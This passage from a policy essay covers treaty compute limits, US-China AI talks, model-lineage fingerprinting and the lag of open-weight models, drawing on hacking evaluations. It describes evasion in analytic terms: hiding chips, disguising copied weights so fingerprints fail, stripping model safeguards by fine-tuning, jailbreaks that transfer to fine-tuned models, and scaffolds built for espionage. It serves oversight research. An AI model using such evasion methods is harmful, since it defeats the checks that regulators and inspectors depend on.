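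Inspectors would be very unlikely to detect small-scale reuse. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as four kitchen ovens, so a satellite won't find them. Yet they are enough to make DeepSeek's distilled R1 models. If the 800,000 training examples averaged 5,000 tokens and training went through them twice, the largest model, with 70 billion weights, took about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is a third of the level at which MIRI's draft requires a declaration, and 16 H100s could do it in about six days.

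A limit on training compute doesn't affect merging or scaffolding at all, and someone who keeps the result private gives investigators nothing to examine.

### Where diplomacy stands

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking governments to pace frontier development. Fist and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, one of the letter's main concerns, but are less sure how much automation would speed up capability gains. They add that rules that apply only to American companies could put those companies at a disadvantage against Chinese competitors.

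American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September during trade talks in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. At the end of that month, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

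The incident channel still needs much work. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to share. A likely case would be an AI agent that breaks into a website in the other country. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, but the Chinese government would want to know much sooner if an accidental AI attack had shut down a Chinese hospital.

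A channel between two countries also leaves out the rest of the world. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals, and an American call to Beijing would not have helped Australia.

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should also help the two sides share good practice in testing advanced models, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. Shared tests could reduce the kind of error behind the unilateralist's curse, even without limits on development.

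After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. This understanding is broader than the one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

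Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start. At the same summit, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. It is unclear what, if anything, that round settled. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

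The United Nations has taken smaller steps. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither can impose limits. China is promoting its own organisation for cooperation on AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed a declaration that supported open-source AI but, according to Özcan and colleagues, didn't address the particular problems of advanced models. The United States and Britain didn't sign it.

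States have so far agreed only on measures concerning talks, warnings and military command. No government has accepted a limit on what its labs may train or publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to stop.

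Bessent's remarks support McGuire's reading. In the interview where he praised the military understanding, he said American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department had announced its new limit on rented chips three days before the two presidents met.

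### Countries that stay out, and countries that cheat

A treaty between the United States and China wouldn't bind other countries. A lab could move to a country that hadn't signed, or rent computers there. The White House asserts that Moonshot used cloud services to train Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, so a country that hosts chips can matter to an agreement even if it has no frontier lab.

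Supporters of a treaty can reply that outsiders would still need chips, and the parties and their allies control nearly all the factories that make them. If an agreement covered nine of the ten equal labs in the earlier example, the yearly risk would fall from 65% to 10%, though it would remain high if the lab left out was the careless one. Refusing chips to outsiders also has the drawback Gomes described, since it gives them a reason to find other suppliers. Continued access to existing models, which MIRI's draft allows, would give outsiders some reason to cooperate.

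The parties might also cheat. Fist and colleagues think the economic and military value of better AI would give each country a strong incentive to do so. A thousand H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month and would fit in an ordinary industrial building.

The low limit helps because a small violation may not matter much. The same thousand chips would need eight years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a scale the largest labs had reached by 2025. To finish it in a month, a cheat would have to hide about 100,000 chips and a power supply big enough for a small city. Inspectors could miss many violations of the limit and still catch an attempt to overtake the frontier. This argument weakens as methods improve, because a hidden cluster of the same size will be able to do more.

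Fist and colleagues compare the search for hidden data centres with the way intelligence agencies support the International Atomic Energy Agency by tracking fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. They also cite Project Vela, an American programme to verify the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. In both cases verification helped make an agreement possible between countries that distrusted each other.

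Chips, like fissile material, are scarce physical objects that inspectors can count. But almost all large data centres do legal work, and the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one day and run a banned experiment the next. A training run is also harder to detect from far away than a nuclear explosion, because it looks like any other busy data centre. Weights are harder still to control because, unlike plutonium, they can be stolen without anything going missing.

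### Reuse below the limits

Even if every state complied with a treaty, people would still fine-tune, merge and distill the models that are already public. The treaty's supporters can answer that the results of such work depend on the quality of the models it starts from. DeepSeek's distilled models all scored below R1, their teacher, on the four tests described earlier. If nobody trains a stronger teacher, distillation alone will probably not produce a much stronger student.

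That answer works for a few years at most. Kembery cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every 8.4 months. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in just over four and a half years and would no longer need a declaration. The parties would have to keep lowering the limits or stop research on better methods. MIRI's team admits that new ways of developing AI could make its agreement less effective.

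An agreement of this kind could still delay the most capable new models, which need large computing clusters, and the delay would give defenders more time to prepare. It would do much less to hinder someone who combines Kimi K3 with better tools and a few thousand training examples.

### Who would hold the power

Under MIRI's plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would decide which training runs are legal, which research is too dangerous and which buildings to search. These two countries already have the strongest labs, and smaller countries might reasonably suspect that the rules were meant to preserve that lead. Governments could also use inspections to steal trade secrets, or use a research ban to target scientists they disliked.

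Supporters reply that a treaty would at least restrain the powerful countries themselves. Export controls deny chips to China without limiting what American labs build, but a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would apply to both OpenAI and DeepSeek. The United States and China would each have inspectors monitoring the other. Verification that reveals the size of a training run but not its contents would also leave less to steal, which is one reason Fist and colleagues want to develop it before states negotiate a treaty.

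This only partly answers smaller countries' concerns. They would have no frontier labs to give up, but they would also lose the chance to build any, while the two leaders would keep their models, chips and experienced staff. Fist and colleagues say that policy should avoid creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. A treaty would likewise have to avoid concentrating power in a few states, but the two governments best placed to write it would gain most from ignoring that requirement.

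## Can anyone keep track of what has been built from what?

Treaty inspectors would look for large training runs, but most derivative models don't need one. To learn what people had made from Kimi K3, a government would have to trace the derivatives themselves. Most public derivatives are on Hugging Face, where developers can choose whether to name the model they started from, and nobody verifies what they enter.

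### Two million models and their parents

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed all 1.86 million models that were public on the site at the time. They collected the model cards, where developers describe their models, and each model's metadata, a short record that gives its licence, languages and task and may name its parent, the model its developer started from. By linking models to their declared parents, they drew family trees of fine-tunes, adapters, quantised copies and merges.

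One of the smaller trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It has 18 children, 5 fine-tunes and 13 quantised copies. Only two of the fine-tunes have children, yet the tree contains 147 models over five generations. Across the site, fine-tunes are much more likely than adapters or quantised copies to have further models built from them, and merges are the rarest kind of derivative.

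Laufer and colleagues then compared the metadata of parent models with that of the models derived from them. Two fine-tunes of the same parent usually resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, because downstream developers tend to change the same things in the same direction. They drop languages, often until only English is left. They also write shorter model cards, about half as long as the parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

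The changes in licences matter most for governance. In about 15% of 320,065 parent-child links, the child has a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on its terms. Gemma derivatives that change licence most often move to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions. Some of these changes probably breach the original licence, and a developer two generations later may never learn that the restrictions existed.

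All this describes what developers wrote about their models, which may differ from what the models do, and it covers only the links they declared. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the site had 2.9 million model repositories by July 2026. That is about a million more than Laufer and colleagues had counted roughly a year earlier, or nearly 3,000 new ones a day. The paper also cites a 2025 measurement of an earlier, smaller collection, in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Developers trained some of those models from scratch, and many others are presumably exercises or abandoned experiments. The records don't show which ones are undeclared derivatives.

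Popular models have fuller records, but with a similar gap. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, but the cards rarely disclosed in any standard form whether the developer had distilled another model or used one to write or grade training data. The paper proposes a standard safety card that would list such influences. This would help honest developers inform each other, but a developer who wanted to hide a teacher model could leave it out.

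### More combinations than anyone can test

Even with a complete register, a government would still have to decide what to test. Among n models there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible groups of three. The table shows how fast these numbers grow, and how long an institute would need to test every pair, assuming for illustration that it could run 500 thorough evaluations a year.

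| Models | Pairs | Groups of three | Time to test every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | About a month |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 10 years |
| 500 | 124,750 | 20,708,500 | 250 years |

The number of models the institute can cover grows more slowly than its budget. With 500 evaluations, the institute can cover every pair among 32 models. Doubling its government budget would let it cover every pair among 45.

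The economist Martin Weitzman studied the same arithmetic in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), which assumes that inventors make new ideas by combining old ones. The number of possible combinations soon grows faster than any economy can. But testing each one takes time and money, so in Weitzman's model the capacity to test combinations eventually limits growth, and the supply of them hardly matters.

For AI, this is partly reassuring, because an institute could reasonably ignore nearly all of the 4,950 pairs. Most will never be merged because nobody will bother. Many can't be, since merging needs a shared architecture and, in practice, a shared base model. Most of the merges that people do make add little. Hitit and colleagues merged random sets of public variants and generally gained less than 1% over the best variant in the set, even with the one method that worked reliably.

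It is hard to choose the few models that deserve a test. Many thousands of developers try combinations, and each checks only whether the result does what they want. The institute has to check everybody's models with one staff, looking for dangers that the developers may not have looked for. It could test widely used base models thoroughly and then examine a derivative only if it has many users or its training involved something dangerous. To do that, it must know which base model each derivative came from.

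Knowing a model's lineage also helps after a problem appears. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) cites evidence that prompts designed to break a base model's safeguards work better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts designed on unrelated models do. Anyone who finds such a weakness in a popular base model can use a family tree to work out whom to warn.

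### Reading a model's parentage from its weights

Researchers can often identify a model's parent without asking the developer. Training starts from random numbers and then changes billions of weights, so two models trained separately end up with quite different weights even if they have the same layout. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's. Researchers can capture this similarity in a small set of measurements called a fingerprint.

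One such measurement is cosine similarity. It takes two lists of numbers, multiplies them position by position, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists (each length being the square root of the sum of squares). The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and about 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. Take a base with three weights, 0.50, −0.30 and 0.20, and a fine-tuned version with 0.52, −0.31 and 0.18:

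(0.50 × 0.52 + 0.30 × 0.31 + 0.20 × 0.18) / (0.616 × 0.632) = 0.389 / 0.389 ≈ 0.999

An unrelated model with weights of −0.20, 0.10 and 0.55 in the same positions scores about −0.05 against the base. Unrelated models could agree on three weights by chance, but almost certainly not on half a million.

modelDNA, a free tool that Bin Adil and Aamir released in July 2026, puts this into practice. A model with 7 billion weights fills about 15 gigabytes, of which the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes. It samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, which makes the samples directly comparable, and takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection. In one trial, a heavily quantised copy of the French model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

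The tool makes three other comparisons, each of which still works after different kinds of changes to a model. It measures how widely the weights vary in each layer and how that changes from the first layer to the last, a pattern that remains even after long further training. It compares some small sets of weights that models use to rescale signals between layers. It also computes singular values, which describe how strongly a table of weights amplifies its inputs in different directions. Someone hiding a copy can shuffle or rotate the weights so that their positions no longer match the original's but the model behaves exactly as before, and this leaves the singular values unchanged.

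modelDNA combines the four results into a probability and reports a match at 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90 it calls the evidence inconclusive, since its makers think a false accusation is worse than a missed copy. They tested it on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent, with eight candidate parents for each. It chose the right parent every time. It also raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, the highest of which scored 0.66.

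These are good results, but Bin Adil and Aamir ran the test on their own tool and acknowledge that it was small. With no false alarms in 107 tries, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%, and with 13 correct answers out of 13, the true success rate could be as low as 80%. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 false accusations in a scan of a million models. They also left two models out of the score because they expected the tool to abstain. modelDNA found no match for one of them, SOLAR, whose developer had stretched a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

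#### Recovering the recipe of a merge

An investigator who has the right candidate models can now work out a merged model's recipe, meaning how much of each variant's change went into it, as well as its base. In the earlier example, a base weight of 0.50 and variant weights of 0.56 and 0.46 gave a merged weight of 0.51. That weight alone isn't enough to determine the recipe, because half of each variant's change gives 0.51, and so does a sixth of the first variant's change with none of the second's. Half a million weights give half a million such equations with the same few unknowns, and only one recipe fits them all well.

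Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on merges with published recipes. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but it did not certify the model as a merge. Two of the three ingredients were almost alike, and the merging method had randomly discarded part of each one's changes, so the fit left too much unexplained. When they tested a descendant of Monarch but left Monarch itself off the list of candidates, the tool attributed 44% of the descendant to one of its grandparents. The tool can measure how well a given list of ingredients fits, but the investigator has to supply the list.

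#### What a determined cheat can do

Published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust, and Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that theirs would hold up against someone able to retrain a model extensively. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to resist cheating. It subtracts the suspected child's weights from the parent's, builds a third model from the difference, and checks whether the child's knowledge and the third model's add up to the parent's.

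They also consider the opposite fraud, in which someone falsely claims that a successful model was built from his own. Their method needs a trusted authority to judge the claim and private evidence from the parent model's owner, including its weights from before training. It may also require a legal complaint to obtain the suspect model's weights. A court in California could arrange this between two local companies, but would find it much harder if one of them were a lab in Hangzhou.

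### Inferring parentage without the weights

Many companies offer fine-tuned models only through a website or a programming interface. Ogawa and colleagues look for such a model's parent using the probabilities the model gives to particular texts. Fine-tuning makes a model's training examples more probable, and any model built from it inherits much of that increase. Suppose one developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and another fine-tunes the result on translation. The final model gives both sets of training examples a higher probability than the base does, but only the translation examples a higher probability than its parent does. Unlike a simple measure of similarity, this comparison also shows which model came first.

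The researchers built 25 small family trees of seven or nine models and tried to reconstruct each one. The table gives the share of models for which each method identified the right parent, first with the actual training examples and then with similar examples that the models had not trained on. TRACE-Edge is their main method, and TRACE-Set is a simpler version whose threshold must be set by hand.

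| Method | With the training examples (%) | With similar examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name the base as every model's parent | 32 | 32 |
| Link the models with the most similar outputs | 62 | 51 |
| TRACE-Set | 84 | 50 |
| TRACE-Edge | 74 | 56 |

An outside investigator will rarely have the training examples, so the second column shows the realistic case. A method that gets the parent wrong 44% of the time can help an investigator decide where to look, but it isn't reliable enough to support an accusation. On trees that started from an 8-billion-weight Llama, TRACE-Edge identified only 23% of parents correctly, which is worse than choosing the base model every time.

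The test was also easier than real life. The investigator knew the base model in advance, had every model in the family, and knew all the tasks anyone had trained on, and none of the models were merges. With access to the weights, a simple measure of distance recovered every link in the same trees, but not which model in each pair was built from the other. Outsiders can therefore establish much more when a developer publishes the weights.

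### Rakuten, Huawei and the Chinese army

Rakuten AI 3.0, the Japanese model built on DeepSeek V3, shows how easy detection can be. GENIAC, a government programme, paid part of the training cost. In its English announcement of 17 March, Rakuten (2026) credited "the best from the open source community" without naming anyone. The Japanese version was slightly plainer. According to Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026), it described the model as based on one from the open-source community, but again did not name it.

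Users were suspicious the same day. World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼 中網民酸*, which relays the Chinese outlet Guancha, reports that some Japanese users noticed the model mentioning China's claim to islands that Japan also claims, and listing Japanese war crimes. Others opened the configuration file and found DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek's licence allows anyone to modify and sell the model but requires a copyright notice, which Rakuten added only after users pointed out that it was missing.

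The model's size was another clue. Rakuten's (2026) model card lists 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active at a time, exactly as in DeepSeek V3. But a matching size or configuration shows only that two models have the same layout. OpenLLaMA has the same layout as Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently, so modelDNA's makers use it to check for false alarms. The copyright notice is stronger evidence, because Rakuten would hardly have added it for a model it had trained from scratch.

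Rakuten could have stated in a sentence what its model was built from, but it didn't, and strangers needed a day to find out. A government that pays for a model can require the developer to disclose this as a condition of the grant. HeadTopics' *経産省、国産AI開発へ5年で1兆円超支援へ 海外依存脱却狙う*, a copy of a Japanese news report, counts ten GENIAC companies that built on existing models, four of them on Chinese ones. This requirement would not affect developers who don't want the money.

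A strong statistical match may do little to settle whether one model was built from another if the company denies it. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, using the pattern of variation across layers that modelDNA also measures. The correlation was 0.927, while unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. The group's analysis then disappeared from the web, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, the dispute continued in the press with no neutral party able to repeat the calculation. Anyone can repeat modelDNA's calculations, but no institution is yet responsible for ruling on the results.

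Chinese military researchers' use of Llama came to light through a paper that Reuters reported on in November 2024. Six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes of the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-weight Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions for commanders. They reported that it beat some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't say how they had measured this or whether the army used the tool. Meta, whose terms prohibited military use, called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised.

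ChatBIT is known to be built on Llama because its researchers said so, not because anyone examined the weights. Later reports about DeepSeek also relied on disclosures. In October 2025 Reuters described Chinese military interest in its models from patents, research papers and about a dozen procurement notices that mentioned them. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. Such documents show what a buyer asked for or a seller claimed, but not what the army has put into service. An army that wanted to hide its use of a model would stop publishing them.

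### Where tracing stops

Fingerprinting requires access to a model's weights, so it can't show what a private model was built from. Private models include secret military ones, but any company can also download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on its own servers without publishing the result.

Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that no method that reads weights can detect distillation, even when both models are public, because the student model inherits none of its teacher's weights.

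Scaffolding is even harder to track, since there may be no new model to trace. If someone sets a few hundred copies of Kimi K3 to work together, a perfect fingerprint would identify the model as Kimi K3, but an official who relied on Moonshot's own test results might badly underestimate what the copies could do together.

### Is the model the right thing to govern?

Arthur Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and GovAI argue in *Position* (2026) that this last problem is growing. They observe that most safety rules assume that a model's abilities depend mainly on its training, and that its developer can therefore test it before release and fix what is wrong. But some improvement comes from outside the model, and they expect pre-release tests to miss more of it over time.

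One source is extra computing while the model runs. By reasoning for longer or making many attempts at a problem, a weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that matched some larger reasoning models by repeatedly combining its own attempts. On several benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Ansari points out in *Beyond Training* (2026) that legal thresholds based on training compute don't count this extra computing. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ if it can make many attempts.

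Scaffolding is another source of AI capabilities. Google's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a debugger and a way to browse code, was the first such system to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber-espionage. Others can freely copy the design of a good scaffold.

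A government may also combine a model with things developers cannot test it with, such as classified weapons data or undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues think the gain could be large but concede that outsiders can hardly estimate it.

The obvious reply is that a regulator with limited staff should keep watching the few companies that train the best models, because the model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and most other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, and a scaffold around a poor model achieves little. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this and want to supplement model testing, not replace it. They answer that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability with outside help, even if the best results still need a frontier model.

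DeepSeek's experiment with 64 answers to each mathematics problem, described earlier, partly supports both sides. The extra attempts helped its small distilled model far more than they helped GPT-4o, so their benefit depended on the model's weights. But the distilled model was cheap and anyone could download it for free, so controlling the largest models wouldn't have stopped people from getting that result. The experiment doesn't show how much a scaffold adds to dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, and Goemans and colleagues call for research to measure this.

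Goemans and colleagues suggest several other things to govern. Companies that build especially capable systems on other people's models could test those systems themselves. Regulators could look at how a whole organisation manages risk, or require AI agents to carry identifiers so that investigators can tell whose agent did what. Cloud providers could verify their customers' identities and watch for unusual patterns of computing. A critic might say that this is premature and would stretch scarce regulators across thousands of companies. The researchers admit that some obstacles may be insurmountable, but think it unwise to wait until testing models has failed before starting work. Google, which employs most of them, would also benefit if downstream companies took on part of the responsibility.

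Cloud monitoring comes closest to filling the gap that fingerprints leave, because a provider can notice heavy use of a private or scaffolded model without seeing its weights. But the provider may have to inspect what customers are doing, which raises privacy concerns. A hacker's search for software flaws may also look the same as ordinary heavy use of AI. Ansari reviewed twenty ways of monitoring and controlling models while they run, and judged that the basic technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use, but that none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove any control inside the model, leaving only those that a platform applies from outside, which don't cover someone who runs the model on their own computer.

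## How far followers trail the frontier, and what holds them back

Nobody can supervise a model that runs on a private computer, but a government can find out how capable such models are. Closed models usually reach each new level of ability first, and open-weight models follow months later. Estimates of this lag in 2026 range from about three to eight months, partly because they measure different things.

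### What the measurements compare

Researchers usually measure the lag by counting the months between the release of an open-weight model and the release of a closed model that did about as well on the same tests. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares models using a method from school examinations. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, assuming that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. A 400-point lead on its scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which means GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time.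 V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag specifically in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its 70 short tasks and a simulated company network. Attacking the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI also examined GLM-5.2 in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the newest results, including one for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

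| Who measured | What they tested | Date of model or result | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open against closed models, overall | October 2025 | about 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open against closed models, overall | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | April 2026 | 8 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, short hacking tasks | April 2026 | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | 6 |
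| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | June 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | June 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated network | June 2026 | just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The lag has no clear trend. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking through most of 2025, so its 2026 results show followers getting closer. But Epoch's October figure is longer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used other groups' data to put the general gap at four to eight months. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese labs were losing rented chips and access to American models' reasoning.

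Even Epoch's own figures give different lags. Its four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that gain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly above GPT-5, which was eight months older, and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the estimated lag depends on how close two scores must be to count as a match.

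A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much better the newest closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses another index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51. That matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Nobody could know in June how long open-weight models would take to reach 60. AISI gives a similar warning about April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Earlier lags can't show how soon an open-weight model will match those two models.

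### How test scores can mislead

On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI's tests included some that the public can't see. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Claude Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. All three models scored between 92% and 100% on three sets of school competition mathematics, so those tests showed little difference between them.

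Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, placing it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. A developer may have trained its model on public test questions or similar ones, which raises its score more than its ability. A private test like PortBench makes this harder. CAISI also chose its tests for V4 Pro before it knew the results, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. However, outsiders can't check PortBench, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls.

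Testers can also make a follower look worse than it is. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Cheaper models can also narrow the practical gap by letting attackers make more attempts for the same money. At advertised prices, a long attack on AISI's simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so about 70 attempts with V4 Pro cost as much as one with Opus 4.6. Repetition won't help if a model always gets stuck at the same step, but it may help if the model sometimes succeeds. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, ten independent attempts would have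 about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Ten runs are too few to establish that rate, though, and failed attempts on a real network might alert the defenders.

CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. Members of the public who ask the same models to write an attack may get a refusal, whereas GLM-5.2 refused none of ten such tasks. An attacker may therefore lose less by using an open-weight model than the scores suggest.

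Easy tasks can hide the gap between leading models and their followers. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it ranked above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. Axios concluded that *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Bloomberg Businessweek then had seven Chinese and American models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Kimi K3's site cost $11.91, and Fable 5's cost $48.99.

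A week after the announcement, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a very different picture. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of the 32-step attack, while the best American models got to step 28.5. The institutes also tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed an attack that could run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Governments worried about cyberattacks have to look at harder tests like these, even if a company that wants a website can reasonably say that the gap has closed.

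### The gap in computing power

Followers have much less compute, though outsiders can only estimate how much. Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, and labels both figures speculative. Kimi K3 probably took more than Qwen3-Max. Unemployment Labs estimated that Kimi K3's final run used thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. If it used 5,000 chips for 75 days at 40% of their rated speed, the run took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest Chinese runs took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Grok 4 used about 25 times as much.

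Epoch gives no compute figure for closed models released after Grok 4 in July 2025, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the gap may have grown or shrunk since then. Besides export controls, a lack of money makes it hard for Chinese labs to close the gap. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Better training methods let a follower catch up with less compute. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of g every year. After t years, the follower can match a run that was gᵗ times as large as its own. It makes up a 25-fold gap when gᵗ = 25, which gives:

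t = ln 25 / ln g

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a rate of 2.8, taken from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which is close to the rate implied by the 8.4-month doubling time that Kembery cited. At a rate of 3, the follower needs 2.9 years to catch up. Even at a rate of 60, it would need more than nine months, longer than any lag measured in 2026.

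### Why followers catch up sooner

Comparing followers with Grok 4 overstates the gap in training compute. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher on Epoch's index, although Epoch estimates that training it took only 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 4.4 times the figure for Qwen3-Max.

Followers' compute also grows while their methods improve. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that found training compute grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. If a Chinese lab's compute grew that fast, the lab would catch up after ln 25 / ln (5g) years. The table shows how much these two corrections matter. A rate of 3 is close to the published estimate, and the higher rates are assumptions that show the effect of faster progress.

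| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Years to close a 25-fold gap, constant compute | Years to close a 25-fold gap, compute growing fivefold a year | Years to close a 4.4-fold gap, constant compute | Years to close a 4.4-fold gap, compute growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
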